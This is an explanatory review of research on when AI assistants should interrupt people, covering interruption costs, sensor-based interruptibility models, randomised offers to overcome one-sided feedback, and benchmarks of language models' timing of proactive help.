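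Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory for goals explains why it is hard to resume an interrupted task. When someone breaks off halfway through a step, their memory of what they were about to do fades while they attend to something else. They must recall it before they can continue, often with the help of a cue such as a cursor at the end of an unfinished sentence. At a breakpoint there is no half-finished step to recall. The theory fits Bailey and Konstan's finding that people turned to the side tasks without a measurable delay but were slow to resume the main ones.

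Interruptions do less harm at coarse breakpoints, such as finishing the onions, than at fine ones, such as putting down the spoon to reach for the salt. Powers (2019) found that interruptions at coarse breakpoints had much the same effect as no interruption. At fine ones, people took longer to resume and reported more workload and frustration. An assistant that speaks at every small pause would therefore lose much of the benefit of waiting. Bailey and Konstan suggest delivering urgent information at the next boundary and holding the rest for a coarser one, up to a time limit.

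Even a coarse breakpoint, such as the gap between two main tasks, isn't always a good moment to interrupt. People who did the side tasks in that gap rated their annoyance at 10.3 when the main task was adding numbers and 4.8 when it was filling in a registration form. One person said that the harder the main task had been, the more they wanted a break before the side task. A cook who has just finished pouring caramel might likewise want a few seconds' rest before hearing about the guests.

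### Getting back to work in a real office

People at work may not return to an interrupted task for hours, whereas laboratory experiments require them to go back to it. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. Within 15 seconds of an alert, they switched to their email program for about 41% of email alerts and to their messaging program for 71% of instant-message alerts.

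After switching to email, people took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any program they had left. When they had responded to the alert at once, they took another sixteen and a half minutes on average to get properly back to what they had been doing. These times varied enormously, and the second had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 27 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people still had not resumed work in their original window two hours after returning to one of the programs they had left.

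Nobody can tell from the log how much of this time away the alert caused. Once in their email program, people read and answered other messages and moved on to other programs, and some of that work may have been more important than what they had left. Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed 14 of the employees, who all said they habitually opened their email without any alert.

People also prepared for the switch. When they did not respond to an alert at once, they finished 1.17 paragraphs a minute before switching, compared with 0.78 before the alert arrived. They returned sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to those covered by other windows. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant should not cover the cook's recipe with its message, because seeing the recipe helps the cook find the place again.

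### Where the 23-minute figure comes from

The popular claim that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption takes its figure from fieldwork by Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, in which observers followed office workers around and timed everything they did. The figure does not appear in the 2008 email experiment.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports on 24 people at a company that provided technology and accounting services. When they broke off a piece of work and resumed it the same day, they took an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds to return to it. In between, they worked on more than two other projects or areas of work. In October 2005, Poynter quoted a magazine article that gave the time as 25 minutes "to return to that task".

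Mark gave the more familiar number, 23 minutes and 15 seconds, in an interview with Gallup about a study of 36 people. It also appears in a set of slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008). In both sources, the number is how long people took to resume the interrupted work, with about two other tasks in between. It doesn't measure how long they needed to concentrate again once they had returned. But a short *Forbes* summary on UC Irvine's website describes the finding as "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus".

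The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. In the 2005 study, the standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so some very long gaps pulled the average up and most gaps were probably much shorter. People also caused about half of the interruptions themselves, by turning to something else unprompted.

The workers in that study described interruptions about their current project as helpful and those that pulled them into a different one as disruptive. The later email experiment found no difference in working time or stress between same-topic and different-topic interruptions. But its same-topic questions did not help anyone answer the emails, so a message that helps with the current task could still be worth the disturbance.

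### Interruptions from AI assistants

An AI assistant often interrupts with ideas about the person's own work, which the person then has to judge. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people with research interview experience each conducted three practice interviews over video. They did the first without help, and in the other two an AI system suggested how to follow up on the answers. One version gave keywords when the interviewer pressed a button, and the other displayed complete questions unprompted.

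Participants said that good suggestions could take more effort than poor ones, because they had to compare a good suggestion with the question they were already forming but could dismiss a poor one at once. One said, "the better it is, the higher the mental workload". Some kept wondering about a suggestion after deciding not to use it.

This finding comes from what people said afterwards. Their ratings of mental load did not differ significantly between the three interviews. With help, they asked nine or ten follow-up questions on average, instead of about six, and rated their interviews as better. The unassisted interview always came first, so practice may account for some of that improvement.

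If the effect is real, it complicates the threshold rule from the previous section, which treats better help simply as a stronger reason to speak. If better help also takes longer to weigh up, how much an interruption disrupts someone depends partly on its content, and a designer cannot estimate this from timing alone.

Interviewers also found the wait for suggestions awkward. It averaged only two or three seconds, but the other person didn't know the reason for the pause.

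An agent can also divide a person's attention while it quietly does what they asked. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day about the short waits while an agent works. Those who stayed to watch often felt they were wasting time, while those who turned to something else found their attention scattered. The agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment, so they had to keep an eye on it as well as on their new task. In an ordinary interruption, by contrast, the person leaves one task and later comes back to it.

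Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's main conversation. It lists decisions the agent has made and suggests directions to explore, but cannot change the agent's work. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web applications with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's page, compared with 35% without it. Their median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 out of 7 to 3, but their median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5.

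Participants welcomed some of this extra thinking. The rest went into interpreting the suggestions and relating them to the agent's work, especially when a suggestion concerned something several steps ahead. One participant, still following up one suggestion when another began to appear, described being caught in a "loop" of thinking ahead. Each person tried Sidecar only briefly on an assigned task, and five mentioned its novelty, so the benefits might fade with use. The results show that someone waiting for an agent is not necessarily free to take on more, even though the wait looks like an ideal time for suggestions.

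### Turning the results into a cost

Some of these measurements can go directly into a calculation of expected value. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, a mid-task interruption added between about 1 and 8 seconds to the main task, depending on the kind of task, not counting the interruption itself. A designer could use such figures when the benefit of help is also measured in seconds, as with code suggestions. Using 23 minutes instead would make the estimated delay hundreds of times larger, and the assistant would hardly ever offer help.

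Time is not an adequate measure by itself, though. In the email experiment, managers whose supervisor called every two minutes spent less time on the task but were more stressed, so measuring only time would make the interruptions look beneficial. These studies don't provide a way to convert a point on a stress scale into seconds or utility. A designer would have to ask people how they would trade stress against time, for example with the gambles described earlier.

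The doubled error rate is hard to use because it applied to the whole session, including tasks that nobody interrupted. The extra errors may come from working alongside an assistant that regularly breaks in, in which case a designer can't attribute them to any single remark. The harm from an error also depends on the setting. A miscounted word in a laboratory does no damage, but a cook who loses track of hot oil could get burned.

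A designer also can't estimate the harm from interruptions by multiplying a standard amount by their number or length. Four interruptions slowed the puzzle solvers only a little more than one did. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) tested interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes and found that they affected reading, visual search and monitoring to different degrees. The effect on monitoring was not proportional to the length of the interruption. People differ too, and Conard and Marsh report that students' belief in their own ability at the puzzle also predicted how well they did.

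The evidence is more useful for comparing one moment with another. In the earlier example of the late guests, we assumed that an interruption does 6 points of harm at a busy moment and only 1 at a breakpoint. Bailey and Konstan's annoyance ratings, 11.4 at busy moments and 7.3 at breakpoints, suggest a smaller gap. If the harm at a busy moment is still 6 points, the same ratio would put the harm at a breakpoint at about 3.8. Since the message loses half a point of value a minute, the assistant should then wait only if the next breakpoint is within a little over four minutes, instead of ten. This is a rough estimate, because annoyance ratings don't measure utility.

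## How can an agent learn when a person is open to help?

To wait for a good moment, an agent has to recognise one, and most systems learn to do this from examples. Each example pairs what the sensors recorded at some moment, such as typing, a calendar entry or the sound of a voice, with a label for how open the person was to an interruption. The agent then predicts the label for new moments from the sensor data alone. Sensor data is easy to collect in bulk, but labels are scarce because they usually come from the person the agent is trying not to disturb.

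### Sensors against human observers

For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues put cameras and microphones in the offices of four university administrators and recorded 602 hours of their working days. About twice an hour, at random times, a computer prompted them to rate themselves from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). The random timing matters because people who choose when to report would probably skip their busiest moments. The administrators were present for 672 prompts and left 54 of them unanswered, nearly always because they were on the phone or with a visitor. The researchers counted those as 5s.

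Before building any sensors, Fogarty and colleagues had coders watch the recordings and note what a sensor could plausibly detect in each 15-second interval, such as whether the administrator was talking or using the mouse. A statistical model used these notes to separate ratings of 5 from all other ratings with 82.4% accuracy. Always answering "not a 5" would have been right 68% of the time.

For comparison, 40 people watched clips from just before the prompts and judged how interruptible the administrator was, as if they were about to walk in. They were right 76.9% of the time, on a slightly smaller set of moments where always giving the same answer would have been right 70.6% of the time. On the full five-point scale they did no better than chance. Compared with the administrators' own reports, they overestimated interruptibility in half of their ratings and underestimated it in only 19%.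 Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt someone tend to see that person as available. If so, a designer who labels training data by watching recordings would build the same bias into the agent.

The 30 most informative measurements all concerned talking or the telephone. The sample was narrow, with only four administrators who nearly always kept their doors open, but later work supported the result. Fogarty, Hudson and Lai showed that real sensors could be accurate enough for such models. According to a talk summary on Microsoft's website, *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, an ordinary laptop with no added sensors can support models that identify the worst moments to interrupt better than human observers do.

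### What a person would pay to avoid an interruption

"Busy" is a crude label, because a phone call disturbs a busy person more than a silent message does. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), therefore put a price on each kind of interruption. They filmed people over the shoulder as they worked and logged their computer activity, calendar, gaze and nearby conversation. Afterwards, each person watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. Participants could also say how many dollars they would have paid to avoid each kind of interruption at each cost level.

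The agent estimates the probability of each level from the sensors and averages the prices:

expected cost = p(low) × price(low) + p(medium) × price(medium) + p(high) × price(high)

Suppose the cook would pay 10 cents, $1 or $4 to avoid a spoken remark, and the agent uses sensor data to assign these amounts probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected cost of speaking is $0.05 + $0.30 + $0.80 = $1.15. Most of this comes from the least likely amount, so an agent that considered only the most likely one would badly underestimate the cost. The cook would pay less to avoid a silent message, and the agent could compare the expected costs of the two options.

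Horvitz and Apacible report the accuracy of models for two people, each trained on part of five hours of recordings:

| Information available | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guessing the commonest level) | 53% | 37% |
| Computer activity | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| Computer activity, calendar, camera and microphone | 73% | 64% |
| Calendar, camera and microphone, without computer activity | 57% | 58% |

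The models would probably score lower than this on recordings from new days. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and tested the models on a random 15% of them. Person 1 changed level only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so most test slices had nearly identical neighbours in the training data.

The models also worked badly for other people. Person 1's model was right 28% of the time for person 2, and person 2's was right 32% of the time for person 1, both worse than always guessing the same answer. A model trained on three people, including these two, reached 55% and 66%. An assistant would therefore need either some labels from its new owner or data from many more people.

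The same method can predict how long it will be until the person can next be interrupted with little disruption, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to wait. For person 1, this prediction was right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the same answer. For person 2, accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%.

### Collecting labels without wearing people out

Few customers would watch hours of video of themselves, so *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video with a small window that appeared at random times with a harp sound. The window had two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy", and disappeared after a minute. If someone did not answer while using the computer or talking, the system recorded "busy".

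After several weeks, models trained for four Microsoft employees correctly predicted 70% to 87% of their held-out answers about whether they were busy. Horvitz and colleagues don't report how accurate it would have been to guess the same answer every time. For someone who is busy 85% of the time, always guessing "busy" would be right that often. For one participant, a program manager, the model learned from 2,365 labels, and the most informative clue was how many different windows had been open in the past five minutes. The participants found the questions "somewhat annoying", which is a drawback in a system meant to reduce interruptions.

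Fogarty (2004), in *Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, proposed two ways to ask people fewer questions. One is to pool answers from many people, so that each person gets at most one question a day instead of more than one an hour. The other is to use people's ordinary reactions to notifications as labels, such as clicking on one, moving the mouse over it or ignoring it.

An agent can observe people's reactions to what it does without asking for feedback, but those reactions are ambiguous. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that someone who dismisses a suggestion may not object to it permanently, and that accepting one doesn't prove that it helped. A cook who waves away a remark about the oven may want to hear it in two minutes. Reactions are also available only for moments when the agent did something.

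### What an agent cannot learn by staying silent

An assistant can learn from the cook's reply to an offer but not from its own silence. This is called one-sided feedback, and it makes some errors last much longer than others. If the assistant overestimates how much the cook wants help while frying, it offers help, the cook refuses, and it lowers its estimate. If it underestimates this, it stays silent and gets no evidence to correct the error. An assistant that learns only from replies to its own offers can therefore become too quiet and stay that way.

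The remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. At each moment, the assistant chooses a probability, offers help with that probability, and records it. An offer that had a 10% chance then counts ten times in the analysis, because it represents itself and about nine similar moments when the assistant stayed silent.

Suppose the assistant's current model sorts 1,000 moments into 200 promising and 800 unpromising ones. The cook would in fact welcome help at 70% of the promising moments and 20% of the unpromising ones, but the assistant doesn't know this. On average, it would collect these results:

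| | Promising moments | Unpromising moments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of moments | 200 | 800 |
| Chance of an offer | 50% | 10% |
| Offers made | 100 | 80 |
| Offers accepted | 70 | 16 |
| Each acceptance counts as | 2 | 10 |
| Estimated moments when help was welcome | 140 | 160 |

The cook accepts 86 of 180 offers, or 48%, but this overstates how often help is welcome. The true figure is the weighted total, 300 of 1,000 moments, or 30%. The model classed more than half of those 300 moments as unpromising, so an assistant that spoke only at promising moments would miss most of the chances to help.

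Learning this requires making some unwanted offers. The cook turned down 64 of the 80 made at unpromising moments. The assistant could cut the chance of an offer at these moments to 1% and make only about eight, but each acceptance would then count 100 times, so one acceptance more or less would change the estimate by 100 moments. If the chance is zero, no weighting can help. An assistant that never speaks while the cook is pouring hot caramel will not learn whether the cook would want it to, but a sensible designer would accept that.

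### What randomised toothbrushing prompts revealed

Health researchers already run micro-randomised trials, in which a computer decides at random, many times for each participant, whether to send a prompt. Because occasions with and without a prompt otherwise differ only by chance, researchers can compare them to measure the prompts' effect.

Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, analysed a trial in which 69 people used an electric toothbrush that recorded when they brushed. Twice a day for 70 days, the system decided at random whether to send a prompt. It sent each prompt at the person's usual brushing time, which they had reported before the trial.

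The times people stated were a poor guide to when they would brush. On 47.6% of the half-days with both a prompt and brushing, people brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, it arrived an average of 2.2 hours before brushing. Gullapalli and colleagues counted a scheduled time as successful if the person brushed within the next three hours. By this measure, the stated times succeeded on an average of 42.5% of the half-days when people brushed.

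They then tested a model that continually learned each person's habits. It predicted the next brushing time and how uncertain that prediction was, and scheduled the prompt earlier when the uncertainty was greater. On the old trial's records, this would have raised the success rate to 52.4%, compared with 46.6% from just moving the stated times about an hour earlier. A linear model made the best predictions, beating a decision tree and a neural network, probably because nobody supplied more than 140 half-days of data.

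In a new trial, the system sends prompts with 50% probability at times the model chooses. For the first 20 people to finish, the model's times succeeded on 58.8% of half-days with brushing, while the times people had stated themselves would have succeeded on 48.8%. This comparison favours the model, because the prompts went out at its times and may have led people to brush closer to those times. In the old trial, any such effect would have favoured the stated times, and the model still gained about ten points, so the improvement in timing is probably real.

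The model did worse than the stated times for one participant in the old trial because that person brushed so irregularly. The results also concern only when prompts arrive, and Gullapalli and colleagues have not yet shown that better timing makes people brush more often or more thoroughly.

### Help triggered by signs of strain

A toothbrushing prompt depends on a daily habit, but someone who is stuck needs help at that moment. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when 32 people answering general-knowledge questions were stuck. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which responds to arousal, and software tracked signs of hesitation in their mouse movements. When a score based on these signals passed a threshold, a window offered help. People who accepted could select any part of the question, and a small language model explained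 it.

The threshold changed after every question. In the main condition, it fell when someone got a question wrong without being offered help, and rose when someone refused help and answered correctly. In a second condition, it moved in the opposite direction, and in a third it moved at random. Each person answered 20 questions in each condition, with the conditions in random order.

| Average | Adjusted to need | Random | Reversed |
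|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers per 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Moments of need without an offer | 21% | 43% | 44% |

The paper's main reported gain, 21 points, is measured against a calibration round that everyone did first. The gains over the other two conditions were 7 and 11 points. Even these may not be due to timing alone. When the threshold was adjusted to need, people accepted about ten explanations per 20 questions, compared with six or seven otherwise, so they may have done better because they got more help. The experiment also did not test offering help on every question or providing a permanent help button, either of which might have worked as well in a quiz.

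Thirty of the 32 participants did not find the offers disruptive, but half described mismatches between when they expected help and when it came. Several complaints were about silence. One person said of a round with fewer offers, "I kept waiting for it". Learning through random offers may therefore frustrate people who have come to expect help, because some of the time it won't come. A designer could randomize only optional remarks, and not anything the cook relies on, such as a warning that the sauce is starting to burn.

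Liu and colleagues avoided one-sided feedback because their system had the correct answers. If someone got a question wrong without being offered help, the system could count the missing offer as a mistake. It also had information in advance about how hard each question was. A cooking assistant usually lacks both kinds of information.

### No agreed measure of success

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, treats this problem as the field's main obstacle. It organises the research around the same comparison of expected benefit and cost that Horvitz used. It divides the work into five layers: the signals an agent receives, its decision, its action, its memory, and the evaluation of the result.

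Two lines of research have developed almost without citing each other, according to An. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers on interruptibility studied the downsides of interrupting people in rigorous detail, but had no agent that could do much once it found a good moment. Since 2024, researchers on proactive agents have had capable systems, but each has rediscovered only some of those downsides. Some penalize false alarms, while others count mental load, breaches of social norms or computing power, and An finds no work that unifies these approaches.

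Some newer work draws on the older studies. Gumbo uses Horvitz's rule from 1999, and Tang and colleagues cite the older work in a framework that combines several of these downsides. But a newcomer could easily miss other lessons from the older studies, such as how badly a model of one person can work for another.

An's more important claim is that open-ended assistance, unlike mobile health, has no validated proximal outcome, which is An's term for a result that researchers can measure soon after a prompt and have good reason to care about. Without one, developers who want to train an agent by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) have no shared, validated reward to use.

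This seems right for the kitchen. Mentioning the late guests helps the cook serve dinner on time, while clearing the counter saves a little work, and no single measurement covers both benefits. An assistant can record whether each offer was accepted, but people also accept help that does them little good, as the trivial code suggestions showed. It can therefore learn from random offers when a cook will say yes, but not whether the cook was better off for it, unless someone also measures that.

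As a step towards a shared measure, An proposes a benchmark for the timing of help that includes an explicit penalty for interrupting. Its scoring methods distinguished several reference strategies when An ran them on 131.5 hours of labelled material. A useful test must be able to do this, but it could still rank the strategies wrongly. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the scores with how much the help benefits people in practice.

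### Privacy

An agent that learns when not to disturb someone has to watch that person. Fogarty and colleagues recorded visitors as well as the administrators, so they put up signs, let people stop the recording for half an hour by pressing the space bar, and agreed to destroy recordings on request. BusyBody needed no video, but it logged window titles, file names and web addresses. A system that watches a kitchen would also record children and dinner guests.

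Tang and colleagues include the loss of privacy in the agent's calculation, along with the harm from interrupting, and allow a cap on the total. If the sensors run all the time, the person loses privacy even when the agent stays silent. The calculation can help decide which sensors are worth having. In the 2003 models, adding a camera and microphone to data from computer activity and the calendar raised accuracy by four points for one person and one point for the other. With gains this small, an office worker could reasonably leave both switched off.

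Someone cooking at the stove produces no computer activity, though, and without it the model for the first person was right 57% of the time, only four points better than always guessing the same answer. Knowing what someone is doing at home may not be enough either. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) describes a one-week study by Cha and colleagues of when a smart speaker should start a conversation at home, and repeats it with simulated residents. In the paper's analysis, decisions varied more during loosely structured activities, which suggests that the type of activity doesn't always show whether someone is concentrating. A home assistant may therefore need more intrusive sensors than an office one to judge equally well.

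One response is to keep the data on the device. BusyBody could run entirely on the user's computer. *Affective Agent* (2026) describes a wearable system whose language model has under a billion parameters, small enough to run locally. The model receives five-minute summaries of bodily signals, decides whether to intervene, wait or do nothing, then checks the decision against the person's history and preferences.

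Processing recordings on the device limits who can obtain them, but guests may still be recorded without their consent, and the device can still draw conclusions its owner doesn't welcome. The agent's behaviour can also reveal those conclusions. Fogarty and colleagues suggested that a phone might tell callers that its owner appears busy, which discloses something about the owner even if no recording leaves the phone. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, proposes letting users see which cue changed the system's behaviour and switch off that kind of inference. This would give owners, but not their guests, more control.

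Keeping data local also conflicts with pooling it to reduce the number of questions. BusyBody's developers' partial solution was to start with a model built from other people's data and give more weight to the personal model as the owner's labels accumulated. Only the people who supplied the starting data would have to share any.

A manual "do not disturb" switch avoids the problem because it needs no sensors. But as Fogarty and colleagues point out, it blocks important messages along with trivial ones, and people forget to turn it off. Fixed schedules depend on people knowing their own routines, and the toothbrushing trial showed how wrong they can be even about something they do every day. A household that values privacy over good timing can still reasonably choose the switch. Others could compromise by setting quiet periods by hand and letting the assistant learn only from replies to its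 offers during the rest of the day.

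## How well do language-model assistants judge when to stay silent?

A language model can write a useful message without being able to tell when to send it. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested timing alone by giving 15 models helpful messages that people had already written and asking only where each one belonged in a group chat. The models did well when they could read the whole conversation first, but when they had to decide as it unfolded, they spoke too early nearly half the time.

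### Timing a message in a group chat

Wang and colleagues recruited 89 people for 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Some groups discussed a research topic and others planned a trip or an event. Afterwards, the participants reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added, such as how long the train takes from Boston to New York. The person who wrote each message and others in the group each marked the best turn for it and a window of acceptable turns, or decided that it shouldn't appear. They then saw one another's choices and could change their own. The resulting benchmark, PITCH, has 384 messages and 1,091 judgments.

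Members of the same group all picked the same best turn for only 30% of messages, although 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone accepted. On average, one person's choice matched another's best turn 41% of the time and fell inside the other's window 76% of the time. The rate of exact matches was only 31% before members saw each other's choices, so some of the agreement came from seeing them. Some messages also had more than one good place. One group's snack suggestion would have fitted when food first came up and again much later, when the group returned to the subject.

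Because of this disagreement, Wang and colleagues counted a placement as a hit if it matched any participant's best turn. They tested each model in three ways:

- **Live.** The model reads the chat one turn at a time and says yes or no to sending the message now. A yes is final.
- **With a short delay.** The model can see five more turns before it decides, and can insert the message a few turns back.
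- **With hindsight.** The model reads the whole conversation and picks one turn.

| | Matched someone's best turn | Fell in someone's window | Fell in everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, short delay | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, hindsight | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Other people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

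The last column covers only messages with a turn everyone accepted. The short delay helped very little, so an assistant can't fix its timing just by pausing a few turns.

In the live test, the models sent 46.4% of their messages before anybody's window had opened and only 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, participants wanted messages about halfway through the conversation, but the models sent them about a quarter of the way through.

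The "other people" in the table were strangers whom Wang and colleagues paid to make the same live decisions. They also tended to speak too early, in 39.7% of cases. Their lead over the models' average on best turns is less than five points. The paper gives the number of their placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, but with either number the lead could be due to chance. The models' scores ranged from 6.2% for gpt-oss-120b to 32.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did clearly better than the strangers. These results suggest that live timing is hard for anyone who can't see where a conversation is going. They are weaker evidence that people are better at it than machines.

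### Why the models spoke too early

Wang and colleagues could read the reasoning of thirteen of the models. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sort the reasons these models gave when they decided to speak. In 92.8% of cases, the only reason was that the message was relevant to the current turn. In 7.0%, the reason was that the moment was right, and in 0.14%, the reasoning included a comparison between speaking now and waiting.

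These figures probably understate how often the models considered waiting, because they cover only decisions to speak and leave out cases where a model considered waiting and then waited. The instructions also had the models decide whether to insert the message "now", not whether a later turn might be better. Prompting for that comparison might improve timing, and Wang and colleagues suggest testing different prompts. Still, a message can stay relevant for a long stretch of conversation, so a model that speaks as soon as the message becomes relevant will usually be early.

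Small error rates also add up in the live test, because a single mistaken yes makes the model speak too early. Suppose the window for a message opens after 20 turns, and the model has a 3% chance of wrongly saying yes at each turn. The chance that it speaks too early is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A model with a 97% chance of being right at each turn could therefore still do as badly as the models in PITCH.

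*Speak When You See It* (2026) describes the same effect in tests of assistants that watch someone carry out a task. The test queries the assistant every five seconds, and one false alarm fails the whole step. Qwen3.8-Max failed 52.9% of the mistake-free steps because of false alarms. An assistant that watches someone cook for an evening must decide hundreds of times whether to speak, so it needs a very low error rate at each check.

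PITCH has the advantage that its answers come from the people who were in the conversation. But they chose with hindsight, and a real message would have changed what the group said next. The test also shows little about whether an assistant should speak at all, since participants wanted a message left out in only 44 of the 1,091 judgments.

### Whether to offer help at all

An older benchmark, ProactiveBench, tests that decision. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it for *Proactive Agent* by recording people's computer use and having a language model generate further events for training. The test set is the 233 stretches of coding, writing and daily life mentioned earlier. After each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent. A proposal counts as correct if the user would accept it, and silence does if the user doesn't need help. Because silent moments are labeled too, the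 agent can learn that it should have spoken, which avoids the problem of one-sided feedback.

Three people labelled each proposal in a smaller set of examples, and Lu and colleagues trained a language model on those labels to act as an automatic judge, because an ordinary model was far too lenient. On 120 test cases, GPT-4o approved every offer that people had rejected and nearly every silence when people had wanted help. The trained judge matched people's labels in about 92% of cases. An untrained model may therefore be both a poor judge of restraint and a poor assistant because it finds almost any offer acceptable.

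Lu and colleagues' best agent, a version of the Qwen2-7B model with extra training, offered help every time the user needed it, but half of its offers were unwanted. It scored 66.5% on F1, which combines recall (the share of moments needing help that the agent caught) with precision (the share of its offers that the user wanted).

F1 is a strange way to measure restraint, because it doesn't count correct silence. If people want help at 60% of moments, an agent that offers good help every time would have a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 75%, which is higher than the F1 of Lu and colleagues' agent.

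### Separating need from acceptance

People sometimes refuse help they need or accept help they don't need. Fu and colleagues' agent, PRISM, therefore estimates both the probability that a person needs help (p_need) and the probability that they would accept it (p_accept). It also has a penalty for a false alarm (C_FA) and a penalty for a miss, or false negative (C_FN).

If the agent speaks, it pays C_FA when the person refuses, so the expected cost is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. If it stays silent, it pays C_FN when the person needed help and would have accepted it, so the expected cost is p_accept × p_need × C_FN. Speaking is the cheaper option when p_accept is at least

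C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a miss. If the assistant is 90% sure that the cook needs help, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1.8), or 0.36. If it is only 20% sure, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.4), or 0.71. The assistant can therefore risk a refusal when the cook clearly needs help, but otherwise it should be fairly confident that the cook will say yes. When the need is certain, the threshold has the same form as Horvitz's.

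PRISM makes a quick estimate first and reasons at greater length only if p_accept is close to the threshold. It reasoned at length in about 11% of cases, which raised F1 from 83.1% to 88.2%. Doing so in every case gave an F1 of 86.8%, so the extra reasoning helped most where the decision was close.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, mostly with a panel of three language models as judges:

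| | Unwanted share of offers | Needed moments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' trained agent | 50.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 98.1% |
| PRISM | 22.9% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, human judges | 29.7% | 99.1% |
| PRISM, human judges | 25.9% | 99.4% |

The first column, which the paper calls the "false-alarm rate", is the share of offers that were unwanted. The term usually means how often an agent speaks at moments when it should be silent, and the two rates can differ greatly. If an agent speaks at all of 100 moments and 77 of its offers are welcome, 23% of its offers are unwanted, but its false-alarm rate in the usual sense is 100%, because it spoke at all 23 moments when it should have been silent.

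PRISM's results are close to this example. Fu and colleagues report that it made the right choice at 76.4% of all moments. Together with the two figures in the table, this implies that PRISM stayed silent at only about two of the 233 test moments, and the human judges' scores imply the same. PRISM therefore beat its competitors by making offers the judges liked better, and hardly ever by holding back.

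The gap between 22.9% and 50.2% is also unreliable. The older agent's figures are identical to those in the 2024 paper, which used the trained judge, so different judges probably scored the two agents. The choice of judge can change the results a lot. For the same basic model, Qwen3-8B, Fu and colleagues report that 73% of offers were wanted, while a later paper that used the 2024 judge reports 15%. The comparison between PRISM and DeepSeek-R1 is fairer because the same judges scored both, and PRISM leads by four or five points.

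### When a cost-based threshold does worse

Fu and colleagues also tried different thresholds on Qwen3-8B before giving it any special training:

| Rule for speaking | Unwanted share of offers | Needed moments caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_accept at least 0.5 | 28.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Threshold from costs only | 40.3% | 38.5% | 46.8% |
| Threshold from costs and need | 31.7% | 72.4% | 70.3% |

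The plain cut-off did best on every measure. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, which is plausible because the last rule uses p_need to set the threshold for p_accept. An error in either probability can therefore lead to a wrong decision, while a plain cut-off uses only one of them.

Rescaling the model's probabilities after training reduced the average gap between stated and actual frequencies from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need, and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance. The better calibration made only a modest difference to the decisions, lowering the share of offers that were unwanted by one or two points.

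A simpler explanation for the poor result may be that PRISM's code sets the threshold for speaking the wrong way round. According to an appendix, the code computes it as p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN), and all reported results use this version. With C_FA = 1 and C_FN = 2, the threshold is 0.64 when the probability of need is 90% and 0.29 when it is 20%, so the agent speaks more readily when help is less likely to be needed. If the appendix is right, the experiments do not test the rule that the paper derives, so they cannot show whether that rule beats a plain cut-off.

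Separating the two probabilities has better support. When PRISM used only the probability of acceptance, 62.5% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 29.1% when it used only the probability of need and 22.9% when it used both.

### A small model that decides when to act

An assistant has to keep checking whether to speak, and running a language model at every check is slow and expensive. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller model to make this decision. Their method represents a person's activity as a graph that links each event to the files, programs, searches and web pages involved. If someone edits the same file five times, all five events connect to one point in the graph. The small model estimates whether the latest event warrants help and which files or pages the help should concern. A language model writes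 the suggestion only if the small model predicts that help is warranted.

The small graph model takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Given one moment that required help and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model that Liu and colleagues trained for this job. Those language models were fairly small, so the result does not show that the graph model has better judgement than the largest language models.

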